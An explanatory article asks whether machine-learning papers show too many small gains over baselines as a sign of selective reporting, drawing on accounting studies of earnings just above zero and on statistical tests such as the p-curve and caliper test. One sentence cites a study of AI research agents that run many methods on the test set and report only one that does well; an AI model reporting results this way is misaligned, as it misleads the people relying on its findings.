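# Do machine-learning papers cluster just above the baseline? Small reported gains as evidence of selective reporting

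## What an improvement claim is and why its size matters

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Many papers in the field make an improvement claim, meaning that the authors propose a new method, run it on a standard task, and show in a table that it scores higher than earlier methods.

The size of an improvement matters because a small one can have many causes other than a better method. A lucky run, generous tuning or a convenient choice of comparison can each add a few tenths of a point. These causes are hard to spot in a single paper, but they might show in a large collection of papers if many results fall just above the baseline and few fall just below it. Accounting researchers have interpreted a similar excess of companies with results just above zero as a sign of managed figures,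 and an excess of machine-learning papers that barely beat the baseline could be interpreted the same way.

### One results table

Suppose a team has a new method for identifying the species of bird in a photograph, and its paper contains this table. The numbers are made up for this example.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard network, 2019 | 88.1 |
| Standard network with extra training data, 2022 | 90.6 |
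| Best earlier method, 2024 | 91.8 |
| New method | 92.1 |

The photographs, the correct answers and the scoring rule make up a benchmark, a shared task that lets different teams compare scores. The numbers above come from its test set, 5,000 photographs that no method uses in training. The new method names 4,605 of them correctly and the 2024 method 4,590, so the improvement is 15 photographs.

Before this paper, the state of the art (SOTA), the best score reported on the benchmark, was 91.8%. That score is also the baseline here, meaning the earlier method or score that the authors compare with their own. The reported gain is the new method's published score minus the baseline's, with the sign chosen so that a positive gain is an improvement. Here the new score is 92.1%, so the gain is +0.3 points. The gain would also be +0.3 if the authors had reported error rates, which fell from 8.2%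 to 7.9%.

The gain would be +4.0 if measured against the 2019 network. A gain therefore depends on the choice of baseline, and the right choice is often unclear. The review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) lists this choice among the design decisions that can change a result. For many tasks nobody can say for certain what the state of the art is, and authors who reuse an older paper's experimental design may inherit its weak baselines.

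Researchers also choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. A team may try forty learning rates for its own method and then run the baseline once with default settings. The gain then reflects the extra tuning as well as any advantage of the method. Careful teams tune on separate data and don't use the test set until the end.

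Chance also affects the score, because training usually starts from random values and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the random seed fixes both. Say the team ran its method with five seeds and got 91.6, 91.9, 92.1, 91.5 and 91.9. The average is 91.8, exactly the baseline's score. The spread of these scores is the run-to-run noise, written σ, and here it is about 0.25 points. If the 2024 score also came from one run with the same noise, the difference between two single runs has a spread of √2 × σ, or about 0.35. Two equally good methods could then easily show a gain of +0.3.

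Every evaluation has a minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two methods that it can reliably distinguish from noise. More seeds or a larger test set will reduce it. Readers can't calculate it from the table above, which gives one score per method and no σ.

### Noise, filtering, selection and fraud

That table could show +0.3 for any of four reasons even if the new method is no better than the old one. Readers often confuse these reasons, and can unfairly accuse authors of one when they are guilty only of another.

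The most innocent explanation for a small gain is noise. In that case, the team ran its method once, got 92.1 and reported it. If every team published whatever it got, methods no better or worse than the baseline would score 0.3 below it about as often as 0.3 above it, so noise alone would not make published gains more common than losses.

The tilt can come from the publication filter, in which projects without a positive result go unpublished. If twenty teams each run a method once, all with a true accuracy of 91.8%, the same as the baseline, and σ is 0.25 points, about ten will land above the baseline. If only those ten write papers, the average published gain is about 0.8σ, or +0.2 points, although no method is better and every published number is reported accurately. Statisticians call the unpublished results the file drawer. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) describes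 the same bias in science generally, where a preference for publishing significant findings pushes published effects upward even when the methods are sound.

Selective reporting happens inside a project, when researchers see the results and then choose which runs, settings, datasets or comparisons to publish. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research, describes a simple case in which many methods are run on the test set and only one that does well is reported. In best-of-k reporting, a team publishes the highest of its k scores. For the five runs above, k is five and the team publishes 92.1, a gain of +0.3. In repeating until ahead, a team makes new attempts until one beats the baseline and then stops, so here it would publish its second run, 91.9, a gain of +0.1.

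Researchers can choose datasets selectively, just as they can choose seeds. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) argues that the demand for a significant improvement gives authors a reason to pick datasets that suit their method. Its analysis suggests that having more public datasets to pick from makes false reporting easier, although one might expect it to keep authors honest.

Selective reporting doesn't require bad faith. A researcher whose first run scores 91.6 suspects a bug, finds one, fixes it, gets 91.9 and stops looking. If the first run had scored 92.1, the same researcher might never have looked for the bug.

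Fraud differs from selective reporting, but the border between them is not sharp. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, defines misconduct as fabrication (making up data or results), falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. Falsification includes omitting results so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Read literally, that could cover a team that hides four poor runs, but not one that writes "best of five seeds" under its table, because readers then know how the result was selected. The code of conduct of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's largest conferences, bans the same three offences. A cluster of results just above zero is not enough on its own to establish what any author knew or intended.

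A comparison from psychology shows how hard it is to separate the publication filter from selective reporting. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) recounts work by Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 96% of 152 standard papers and 44% of 71 Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. That guarantee removes the filter, but the format also limits selective reporting by committing researchers to a plan before they see data. Researchers may also save the format for their riskier ideas. All three could contribute to the 52-point gap.

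### Why reviewers and authors treat zero as a line

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at yearly conferences, where other researchers score each submission. ICLR (2026), the International Conference on Learning Representations, received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355, or 27.4%. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of a little over four each.

People with that much to read take shortcuts. The Gradient's essay *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?* argues that an overloaded reviewer needs only one reason to give a low score and move on, and a missing SOTA result is a convenient one. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of the field that deals with human language.) Reviewers often take a SOTA claim as proof of a contribution and its absence as evidence that there is none. In ACL's *Reviewing Advice* (2021), the chairs of the main NLP conference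 complained that some earlier reviewers had given low scores to any system that failed to reach SOTA. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several NLP conferences, now warns reviewers against objecting that results do not surpass the latest SOTA or that they are negative. Its guidelines state that SOTA results are "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution".

It is less clear how common the habit is. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, labelled 500 passages from the weaknesses sections of NLP reviews. The most frequent shortcut was a demand for extra experiments without proper justification, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors. Missing SOTA was not among the top three, which suggests that reviewers don't look only at whether a method beats the best earlier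 score. But the reviews date from 2022, after the guidelines had begun to discourage these shortcuts. And if researchers already hold back methods that lose, the objection will be rare in reviews however strongly reviewers feel about it.

Authors have reason to be cautious. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses a simple model of ICLR 2026 that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings. In that model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their rating by a single level. The figure is a rough guide, because real decisions involve more judgement than averaging. Still, an author who expects a close call will not want to give any reviewer an easy objection, such as a bottom row that scores worse than the row above it.

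Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, gave the fullest account of this incentive. They admit at the outset that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for lacking competitive results. Conferences ask reviewers to judge significance, relevance and novelty, but these are abstract and hard to gauge, so scores become a stand-in for a paper's worth. They argue that a drug that heals more people faster has plainly done some good, whereas a higher score on a popular image benchmark may not have. Researchers respond by choosing safe projects that are likely to yield a small gain. They also have little reason to re-run existing methods, because a new method has a much better chance of publication. As more papers with winning results appear, researchers become more inclined to submit only such papers.

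The paper also answers the objection that a failure tells readers little, since the authors may have tuned badly or made a programming error. Karl and colleagues reply that a tiny gain may equally come from one lucky setting or cherry-picked datasets, and that careful experiments address both problems. The reply is fair but incomplete. A convincing negative result usually takes more effort than a positive one, because a single sound success is enough to show that a method can work, but a single failure shows only that one attempt did not. Even ideal reviewers would therefore have some preference for positive results. Karl and colleagues partly agree, granting that the average paper with an improvement is likely to matter more than the average paper without one, and they do not want negative results to make up the majority.

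They define the usual null hypothesis as the claim that a proposed method does not perform significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A positive result rejects that hypothesis, and a negative result fails to. By this definition the bird paper, with a gain of 0.3 points and a σ of 0.25, probably has a negative result, even though the new method has the best score in its table. The formal threshold is therefore above zero by an amount that depends on the noise, while a reviewer who only checks which number is highest applies a threshold of zero.

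The first remedy Karl and colleagues list is for conferences and journals to create tracks and special issues that invite negative results. NeurIPS (2026) moved toward this on 16 April 2026, when it asked authors in its main track to choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. Reviewers use the same form for all five types but interpret the criteria differently for each.

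The new category covers only some negative results. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines exclude papers that merely report that an experiment did not go as hoped. A negative result needs deeper analysis, should change how researchers approach an important question, and must contradict a popular belief. NeurIPS gives two examples. One proves that a risk score cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and the other shows that the classical explanations of why trained models work on new data fail for neural networks. Neither is about a new method that lost to its baseline. If the bird classifier had scored 91.5%, a paper about it would have qualified only if it could explain the loss and the loss surprised people.

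Other parts of the rules loosen the threshold somewhat more. Theory papers need not outperform anything. Reviewers of General papers must still consider whether the work handles a difficult task "in a better way than previous work", but that is one question among several, and the guidelines call new insight from evaluating existing methods equally valuable. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) adds an official track for studies that check published claims. The NeurIPS handbook also tells reviewers not to reject a submission because of a comparison with work that appeared online after 1 March 2026, though this doesn't remove the expectation that a paper outperform earlier work.

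### Too many small gains, compared with what?

The precise question is whether gains just above zero are more common among published improvement claims than they should be. The answer depends on what we compare them with. Here are invented counts of reported gains in three fields.

| Reported gain (points) | Field A | Field B | Field C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 to −0.5 | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 95 | 12 | 50 |
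| 0 to 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 165 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Above 1.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In all three fields, most of the positive gains are below one point, which is not suspicious in itself. In a mature field, each new method has to beat the best earlier one, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so we would expect small gains from honest work.

A density jump is a sudden change in how common results are from one side of a threshold to the other. If f(x) is the density of reported gains at x, there is an upward jump at zero when f is clearly larger just above zero than just below it. Field A has no such jump, since 95 and 100 could easily lie on one smooth curve. Fields B and C both have one. But Field B is identical to Field A above zero, so a reader who looked only at papers that beat the baseline could not tell the two fields apart.

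Fields B and C also differ. Field B has a normal number of narrow wins but hardly any losses, as though the losses had vanished. Field C has as many results as Field A, but 65 of them are just above zero instead of below it. Both fields show a jump between narrow losses and narrow wins, but only Field C has more narrow wins than one would expect from the larger gains. So "more common than they should be" can mean more common than narrow losses, or more common than a smooth curve through the rest of the gains would predict, and evidence for the first is not by itself evidence for the second.

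The evidence on machine learning comes from gains collected from published papers, experiments that vary seeds and tuning, competitions where the losing entries stay visible, and new tests of published methods. The methods for interpreting this evidence come from accounting and statistics, where researchers have long disputed what a jump at zero in a distribution can prove.

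## The jump at zero in company earnings and the dispute over its cause

A company's earnings are its profit or loss over a quarter or a year. Investors compare them with three thresholds: zero, the company's earnings in the same period a year before, and the average forecast of the analysts who follow the company. Earnings minus the year-earlier figure is called the earnings change, and earnings minus the forecast is called the earnings surprise. Companies usually report earnings per share, so these differences can be as small as a cent.

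Executives have some lawful discretion over the earnings they report. Much of it comes through accruals, which are entries for money that a company has earned or owes but has not yet received or paid. A company that sells on credit, for instance, has to estimate how many customers will never pay. A more optimistic estimate raises this year's profit and lowers a later year's, when the bills go unpaid. *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) defines earnings management as the strategic use of such discretion to influence the earnings that outsiders see. The definition includes changes to the business itself, such as cutting prices to boost sales or putting off maintenance.

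An analysts' forecast resembles a SOTA score in that outsiders treat reaching it as success and falling short as failure, however small the margin. Both can also be influenced. Degeorge and colleagues describe executives who talk analysts' expectations down as the announcement approaches, and machine-learning researchers can similarly pick a weak baseline. But analysts are trying to predict the result, so earnings should cluster around the forecast even if nobody manipulates them. A SOTA score is a record, and many honest attempts will miss it. It is more like last year's earnings, because beating either one raises the target for next time.

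### Finding the jump

Hayn found in 1995 that too few companies report small losses and too many report small profits, as Dechow, Richardson and Tuna recount in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?* (2003). In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (1997), Burgstahler and Dichev found the same pattern in earnings changes, where small decreases were unusually rare and small increases unusually common. They divided earnings by the market value of the company's shares at the start of the year so that they could put large and small companies in one histogram. They concluded that companies manage their earnings to avoid losses and decreases.

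The usual test compares the count in one bin of the histogram with the average of its two neighbours. Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, give it in this form for the bin just below zero:

z = [N₋₁ − ½(N₋₂ + N₁)] / s

s = √[N p₋₁(1 − p₋₁) + ¼ N (p₋₂ + p₁)(1 − p₋₂ − p₁)]

N₋₁ is the count in that bin, N₋₂ and N₁ are the counts in the bins to its left and right, N is the total count, and each p is a bin's share of the total. The standard error s is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance. A z below about −2 means the bin holds fewer observations than chance would easily explain.

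The invented fields from the previous section show what the test can detect. In Field B, the bin just below zero holds 12 results and its neighbours hold 10 and 100, so the expected count is 55 and the shortfall is 43. With s at about 5.4, z is −8.0. In Field C z is −6.8, and in Field A it is +1.0. The test finds a jump in both B and C, although the narrow losses vanished in B and turned into narrow wins in C.

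It has other weaknesses, which Chardonnens and colleagues list. For a jump of a given size, z grows with the sample, so it is a poor way to compare years with different numbers of companies. The right-hand neighbour is on the far side of zero, where the count may itself be distorted. They prefer to draw a smooth curve through the histogram and measure how far each bin departs from it. (Other fields have their own tests for jumps in a density.)

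Degeorge and colleagues extended the evidence to forecasts, using quarterly figures for 5,387 companies from 1974 to 1996. They kept earnings in cents per share and used the bins around each threshold to estimate the count expected there without a jump. Values above 2 on their test statistic reliably indicate a jump. The statistic was 6.61 for matching last year's earnings, 5.63 for meeting the forecast and 4.36 for reporting a profit of at least one cent.

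The jump at zero is easy to see in earnings changes because the most common change was a rise of 3 cents, which puts the jump to one side of the peak. Surprises peak at zero, so the extra pile-up there is hard to see by eye. The average surprise was −5.43 cents and the median was zero, which is consistent with most companies meeting or just beating the forecast and a few missing it by a lot.

They also ranked the thresholds by checking whether each jump still appeared when companies had met or missed the others. The jump at a positive profit always appeared. The jump at last year's earnings appeared only among profitable companies, and the forecast mattered only to companies that had met both other thresholds.

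If companies borrow earnings from next year to reach a threshold this year, their results next year should be worse. Degeorge and colleagues tested this on companies whose last quarter had improved. Those that had fallen short of the previous year's earnings by 1 to 5 cents gained an average of 9.48 cents the following year, while those that had matched it or beaten it by up to 4 cents gained 7.10, as borrowing would produce. But companies that had beaten it by 5 to 9 cents had less reason to borrow, so they should have gained more than the narrow winners, and they gained only 6.53.

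### Jumps that nobody intended

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argued that the shape of these histograms is not in itself evidence of earnings management. They attributed the shape to the scaling of earnings, the selection of companies, and differences between profitable and loss-making companies.

Dividing earnings by market value can create a gap just below zero even if no company has manipulated its accounts. Suppose one company earns $1 million and investors value it at $100 million, while another loses $1 million and, because of the loss, is valued at $40 million. Their scaled earnings are +0.010 and −0.025, so the loss is now further from zero than the profit. If the same happens to thousands of companies, few are left just below zero. Durtschi and Easton's 2009 sequel, also called *Earnings Management?*, offers this kind of difference in how prices relate to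 earnings as a simple explanation of the most-cited histogram.

Degeorge and colleagues, who do believe in earnings management, had already found another problem with scaling. Companies round earnings per share to the nearest cent. Dividing these rounded figures spreads those of one cent over many values but leaves those of zero at zero, which creates a false pile-up there. They thought the extreme dip in Burgstahler and Dichev's histogram of earnings changes was most likely spurious for this reason, though they found a jump in the unscaled figures too.

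Selection removes losses from the sample. A database that covers only companies that analysts follow may leave out many loss-makers, and stock exchange listing rules have favoured profitable companies. Dechow and colleagues found preliminary evidence that selection explains part of the jump and that scaling affects its size.

Beaver and co-authors proposed in 2007 that taxes and special items also contribute to the jump. Tax shrinks profits toward zero but shrinks losses less, while special items, such as a large write-down of a failed investment, tend to push losses further from it. In the extreme case where profits bear 30% tax and losses get no relief, profits that were spread over $10 million fit into $7 million after tax, so the density just above zero rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. The density just below zero stays the same, so tax would create a jump even if no manager manipulated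 earnings.

The tax effect is too small to explain the whole jump, however. The yearly figures that Chardonnens and colleagues give for 1987 to 1994 imply that the ratio of very small profits to very small losses was typically about 2.8 times what a smooth curve would predict. Tax at 30% would account for perhaps a third of that excess on a logarithmic scale, and less if losses earned some tax relief.

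Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, reply that Durtschi and Easton showed only that the jump disappears under different scaling and selection choices, not that the original choices created it. A jump can also disappear because the test has become too weak to detect it, as might happen if a researcher discarded most of the sample.

Their main example is the width of the bins. The median company in the smallest quarter of their sample was worth $7.5 million, and in the largest quarter $1,983 million. A large company can probably shift its earnings by far more dollars than a small one can, so no single width suits both. Wide bins mix the few managed results of small companies with many unmanaged ones. If the bins are narrow, the managed results of large companies spread over several of them, which blurs the edge of the trough below zero.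 Burgstahler and Chuk used unscaled earnings from US company accounts for 1990 to 2009 and adjusted the bin width to company size. They found significant jumps in the three larger quarters of the sample and inconclusive results in the smallest, which had counted most heavily in Durtschi and Easton's design.

This is a good answer to the claim that scaling alone produces the jump. But sorting companies by market value may let some of the price effect back in, because investors mark down companies that they expect to lose money. Comparisons that hold scaling and selection fixed and change only the incentive are more persuasive. Burgstahler and Chuk cite several studies that find jumps in earnings measures that managers have reason to care about, but not in closely related measures that they have little or no reason to care about. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling*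 (2014) similarly compares two versions of earnings per share for the same company and year, one that the company published at the time and one that it recalculated later under a new accounting standard. Decreases of one cent were too rare, as Degeorge and colleagues had found, and neither scaling nor sample selection could plausibly explain this.

### Looking for the cause in the accounts

If executives use accruals to turn small losses into small profits, companies with small profits should have unusually high accruals, unlike companies with small losses. Dechow and colleagues tested this on US data from 1988 to 2000. They predicted each company's accruals from its sales growth, its property and equipment, and its accruals the year before. The remainder, called discretionary accruals, serves as an estimate of the part that managers chose.

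Companies with small profits had high discretionary accruals compared with companies in general, but so did companies with small losses. The two groups also had similar shares of companies with positive discretionary accruals. When Dechow and colleagues looked only at companies whose discretionary accruals had lowered their earnings, the jump was just as large. If discretionary accruals caused the jump, it should have been smaller or absent among these companies.

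They suggest that accruals may not be the cause, or that the measure may be too crude to detect the management that takes place. Their best model explained only 20% of the variation in accruals, so the unexplained part must reflect a good deal besides managers' choices. The measure did tend to be high in 48 cases in which the US securities regulator had alleged inflated earnings, so it can detect gross manipulation, but it may miss the cent or two that carries a company over a threshold.

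Executives may also avoid a loss by changing how the company operates. Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found signs of this in companies with small annual profits. Such changes alter real sales or spending, so a search for odd accruals could overlook them. They also make it less clear what counts as earnings management, because, as Dechow and colleagues point out, staff may simply work harder when a profit is within reach.

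Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed and interviewed more than 400 finance executives for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. The executives said they would rather take actions that might harm the company in the long run than manage earnings through lawful accounting choices, and 78% would give up economic value to make earnings smoother. They named earnings in the same quarter of the previous year and the analysts' forecast as the two most important benchmarks, whereas Degeorge and colleagues had ranked avoiding a loss first. Priorities may have changed between the two studies, since Dechow and colleagues found that the jumps at zero profit and at zero change in earnings had shrunk over time while the jump at the forecast had grown.

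The survey is strong evidence of motive, because executives had little to gain from admitting that they sacrifice value. It is weaker evidence of how they manage earnings, because only about one in ten of those approached replied, and the survey came soon after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, when few executives would have wanted to confess to adjusting the books. Other survey evidence concerns what finance chiefs believe about other companies. Burgstahler and Chuk cite a survey by Dichev and colleagues in which 99.4% of finance chiefs believed that at least some companies manage earnings, which is a weak claim. Laurie Havelock, in IR Magazine, reports a stronger one from work by the same researchers, in which finance chiefs said that one company in five intentionally misrepresents its earnings.

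*Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) again points to accruals. Its test relies on the fact that inflating earnings in one period lowers them later. If a company used accruals, the later fall should appear in its accruals, and if it cut advertising or other spending, mainly in its cash flow. The paper compares companies that met the fourth-quarter forecast or beat it by one cent with companies that missed by one or two cents. Earnings were less persistent in the first group because of higher accrual expenses later. The paper found no sign of changes to operations, which makes sense because it is hard to change a business in the last weeks of a quarter.

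That is better evidence than a histogram, because it follows companies from one side of the threshold into the next period. Yet Gerakos and colleagues write that no strong evidence connects the jump to discretionary accruals. They also quote Ball, who says the belief that earnings management is rife is one of the most incorrect in accounting. Ball asks how academics could use public data to detect what auditors, who know far more, apparently cannot.

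### A jump that faded

The jump at zero has mostly disappeared in the United States. According to Chardonnens and colleagues, Gilliam and co-authors reported in 2015 that it had become imperceptible from about 2002, when the Sarbanes–Oxley Act tightened company reporting rules after Enron. The timing looked like good evidence that earnings management had caused the jump. Burgstahler and Chuk argued against Durtschi and Easton that scaling and selection had not changed in 2002 and so could not have produced a jump that ended then.

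But the sample had changed. During the dotcom boom of the late 1990s, many companies with almost no revenue joined the stock market at very high valuations. Their losses were tiny when divided by their market values, so these companies fell into the bin just below zero and filled the gap. Chardonnens and colleagues studied 161,072 company-years from 1987 to 2019 and excluded companies with sales below $2 million, whose share of the sample had risen from 6.9% in 1995 to 15.7% in 2003. Without them, the decline was gradual, with no sharp break in 2002. Here are some of the yearly results for the remaining companies, as departures from the smooth curve.

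| Year | Smallest losses | Smallest profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | −68% | +60% |
| 1997 | −39% | +45% |
| 2000 | −7% | +26% |
| 2002 | −41% | +7% |
| 2006 | −5% | +12% |
| 2010 | −41% | −11% |
| 2019 | +29% | −11% |

The jump returned in 2010 and had reversed by 2019. In 2002 and 2010, many small losses were missing, but there was no matching surplus of small profits. Chardonnens and colleagues observe that the shortfall is generally larger than the surplus, so the missing losses were not all reported as the smallest profits. Some may have been reported as slightly larger profits, and others may never have been in the sample.

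They aren't certain what caused the decline, but they think the New York Stock Exchange may have contributed to it. Before 1995 the exchange made positive income an important condition for staying listed, and it then relaxed the rule in stages. If so, companies had less reason to avoid a small loss, and fewer of them did. Earnings management would still explain the jump, though the listing rule may also have kept loss-makers out of the sample.

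Gibbs, Simcoe and Waguespack (2022), in *Does Earnings Management Matter for Strategy Research?*, estimated how often companies shifted their reported earnings from a loss to a profit. Using data on US public companies from 1992 to 2018, they divided earnings by total assets and fitted a flexible curve to the histogram of these ratios, leaving out a zone around zero. They extended the curve through that zone to estimate what it would have contained without such shifts. The difference between the actual and estimated counts implies that companies turned a loss into a profit in 15.5% of all company-years.

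The estimate depends heavily on the method. It falls to 10.5% without financial and public-sector companies, and a different model for the non-financial companies gives about 6%. Gibbs and colleagues chose the zone so that the missing losses would match the extra profits, within statistical error. This assumes that results moved across zero, as in Field C, rather than vanishing, as in Field B. They checked for vanishing by leaving out companies that dropped out of the database before 2018, and the findings were similar.

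To separate accounting from extra effort, they repeated the analysis with cash flow, which is harder to adjust on paper. Only 4% of company-years appeared to shift, and none among non-financial companies, so they infer that most of the jump in earnings comes from manipulation. This inference is shaky because a company that works harder to turn a small loss into a small profit may have had cash flow well above zero all along, and its effort would then leave no jump at zero cash flow either. Their other evidence is better. Companies with profits just above zero had unusually smooth earnings relative to their cash flows over the previous three years, which points to accounting choices.

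### What a jump can establish

A jump at a threshold shows that something affects results on the two sides differently. In accounting, the proposed causes have included executives, hard-working staff, investors, tax law, stock exchanges and the researchers' own arithmetic, and several probably contributed. Other kinds of evidence strengthened the case for earnings management, such as the lack of a jump in similar figures that nobody had a reason to manage, and what happened a year later to companies that had narrowly cleared the threshold.

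A study of machine-learning papers would need similar checks. Dividing rounded gains by the baseline score could create a false pile-up, and collecting papers from a list that records only new state-of-the-art results could create a false gap. For comparison, researchers could use the score differences between two older methods in the same results table, since the paper's authors invented neither and have less reason to care which one wins. If those differences showed the same jump at zero, a preference for one's own method could not explain it.

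Burgstahler and Chuk accept that even if the cause of a jump were well established, the jump would not identify the companies responsible. In *Earnings Management to Avoid Losses and Earnings Decreases*, Burgstahler and Eames (2003) found that professional analysts expect companies to avoid small losses but cannot consistently tell which ones are doing it. Companies listed on the stock market must publish their losses, whereas a research team whose method loses to the baseline can leave the result unpublished.

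## Statistical tests for results that just cross a threshold

Psychologists, political scientists and economists can leave failed results unpublished, just as machine-learning researchers can. Several groups have developed tests to detect signs of this in published results, and most of these tests use p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. With the noise assumed for the invented bird paper, two equally good methods would differ by 0.3 points or more, in either direction, about 40% of the time, so the paper's 0.3-point gain has a p-value of about 0.40.

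By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This is equivalent to a z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, above 1.96 or below −1.96. The bird paper's gain has a standard error of about 0.35 points, so its z-score is only 0.85.

P-hacking means trying further analyses to turn a non-significant result into a significant one. A researcher who gets a p-value of 0.08 might collect more data, drop some outliers or switch to another measure, and stop when the p-value falls below 0.05. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons point out in *P-Curve* (2014) that p-hacking undermines a common argument for trusting a finding that many studies support. If an effect doesn't exist, only about one study in 20 will find it without p-hacking, so ten published findings would imply about 190 unpublished failures, which is hard to believe. But researchers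 who p-hack need to discard only the failed analyses, not whole studies, so ten studies may be enough to produce ten findings.

### The p-curve

The p-curve is the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies. To draw one, a researcher takes the p-value for the main hypothesis of each study, discards any above 0.05, and counts the rest in five bins, from 0–0.01 up to 0.04–0.05. The curve leaves out non-significant results because many of them are never published. The p-values must be independent.

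If the effect doesn't exist, the curve is flat. By definition, 5% of studies then have a p-value below 0.05, 4% have one below 0.04, and so on, so each bin of width 0.01 gets 1% of all studies. If the effect is real, small p-values are more common than large ones. How much more common depends on power, the probability that a study of a real effect gets a significant result. Simonsohn and colleagues calculate that studies with 46% power produce about six p-values below 0.01 for every one between 0.04 and 0.05. At 79% power, the ratio is about 18 to one.

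P-hacking can tilt the curve toward 0.05, because a researcher who stops as soon as the result is significant will often stop just below that threshold. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated a researcher who studies a nonexistent effect and repeats the analysis after every five new participants per group. The resulting p-values were more common near 0.05 than near zero. When they simulated p-hacking of real effects, the curve still leaned clearly toward small p-values at 79% power, and it tilted slightly toward 0.05 only when power was as low as 14%. A curve that leans toward small p-values is therefore evidence that at least some of the effects are real, but p-hacking may still have exaggerated them.

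The simplest test counts p-values below 0.025. Without a real effect, each significant p-value has an even chance of falling there, so five out of five would happen with probability 0.5⁵, or 0.031. A more sensitive test uses the exact values. Suppose three studies have p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04. Dividing each by 0.05 gives 0.02, 0.04 and 0.80, the probability of a significant p-value at least that small if there is no effect. Fisher's method combines them:

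−2 × (ln 0.02 + ln 0.04 + ln 0.80) = 14.71

A chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, two per study, exceeds 14.71 with probability 0.022, so these three studies are unlikely to come from a flat curve.

The p-curve is much worse at detecting p-hacking. Replicability Index's *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021) argues that some kinds of p-hacking produce no noticeable tilt toward 0.05. Simonsohn and colleagues note that the tilt depends on how closely successive p-values are correlated. If there is no effect and a researcher starts afresh each time, then reports the first significant result, that result is equally likely to fall in any bin and the curve stays flat. Retraining a model with a new seed is closer to a fresh start than to a second look at the same data, so a p-curve would probably miss p-hacking done this way.

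### The caliper test and economics journals

Gerber and Malhotra introduced the caliper test in 2008. Like the earnings histogram test, it compares results on both sides of the threshold. As Replicability Index's *Publication Bias* describes, the researcher converts each p-value to a z-score, chooses a narrow window around 1.96, and counts the results in each half. A 10% window runs from 1.764 to 2.156. If nothing unusual happens at the threshold, a result in the window should be about equally likely to fall in either half.

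Suppose the window holds 100 results, 60 of them above 1.96. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses with probability 0.028, so the excess is significant. With 6 out of 10, the probability would be 0.38, which is not significant. With 5,100 out of 10,000, it would be 0.023, so even a slight imbalance can be significant in a large collection.

That sensitivity is a problem because an imbalance can occur without selective reporting. The expected counts just above and just below 1.96 match only if the distribution of z-scores is level there. If all studies have equal power, this happens when power is about 50%. If every study had 80% power, a window extending 10% on either side of 1.96 would contain about 18% more results above the threshold than below it, even without selection. Replicability Index describes a simulation with high average power, fewer than 200 studies and no bias,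 in which the caliper test indicated bias every time.

*Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020) applied this approach to 21,740 test results from 684 articles published in 25 leading economics journals in 2015 and 2018. It compared four methods of estimating causal effects. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance. The other three methods don't require researchers to do this. Difference-in-differences compares changes over time in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one. Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Instrumental variables use an outside factor that influences the suspected cause.

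Within 10% of the threshold, instrumental-variable articles had 18% more significant results than non-significant ones, difference-in-differences articles had 25% more, and regression-discontinuity articles had 3% more. Randomised trials had slightly fewer significant results than non-significant ones. Brodeur and colleagues also compared each method's z-scores with the distribution expected without selection. About 16% of the instrumental-variable results that would have been non-significant appeared to have moved into the significant range, against 1.5% for randomised trials.

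The 18% excess would be weak evidence on its own, since high power could produce it. The contrast with randomised trials strengthens the evidence, although the methods may differ in power too. An excess at a second threshold is more persuasive. Economists usually want the first-stage F-statistic, which measures the strength of an instrument, to exceed 10, and Brodeur and colleagues found too many values just over 10. Instrumental variables leave a researcher many choices, which would explain why both excesses appear in studies that use them.

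They also compared published articles with earlier drafts to check whether journals were responsible for the excess. The distributions did not differ meaningfully, so the excess was there before the journals' reviewers could have changed it. Researchers may still have anticipated what reviewers would want, and some may never have written up their failures.

### The density test

A density test can distinguish a jump at a threshold from a slope. McCrary proposed the best-known version in 2008 to check regression discontinuity studies. Suppose every student who scores at least 60 in an exam gets a scholarship, and economists estimate its effect by comparing students just above and just below 60. The comparison is fair only if students can't control their marks precisely enough to choose which side of 60 they land on. If they can't, the density of marks should be continuous at 60.

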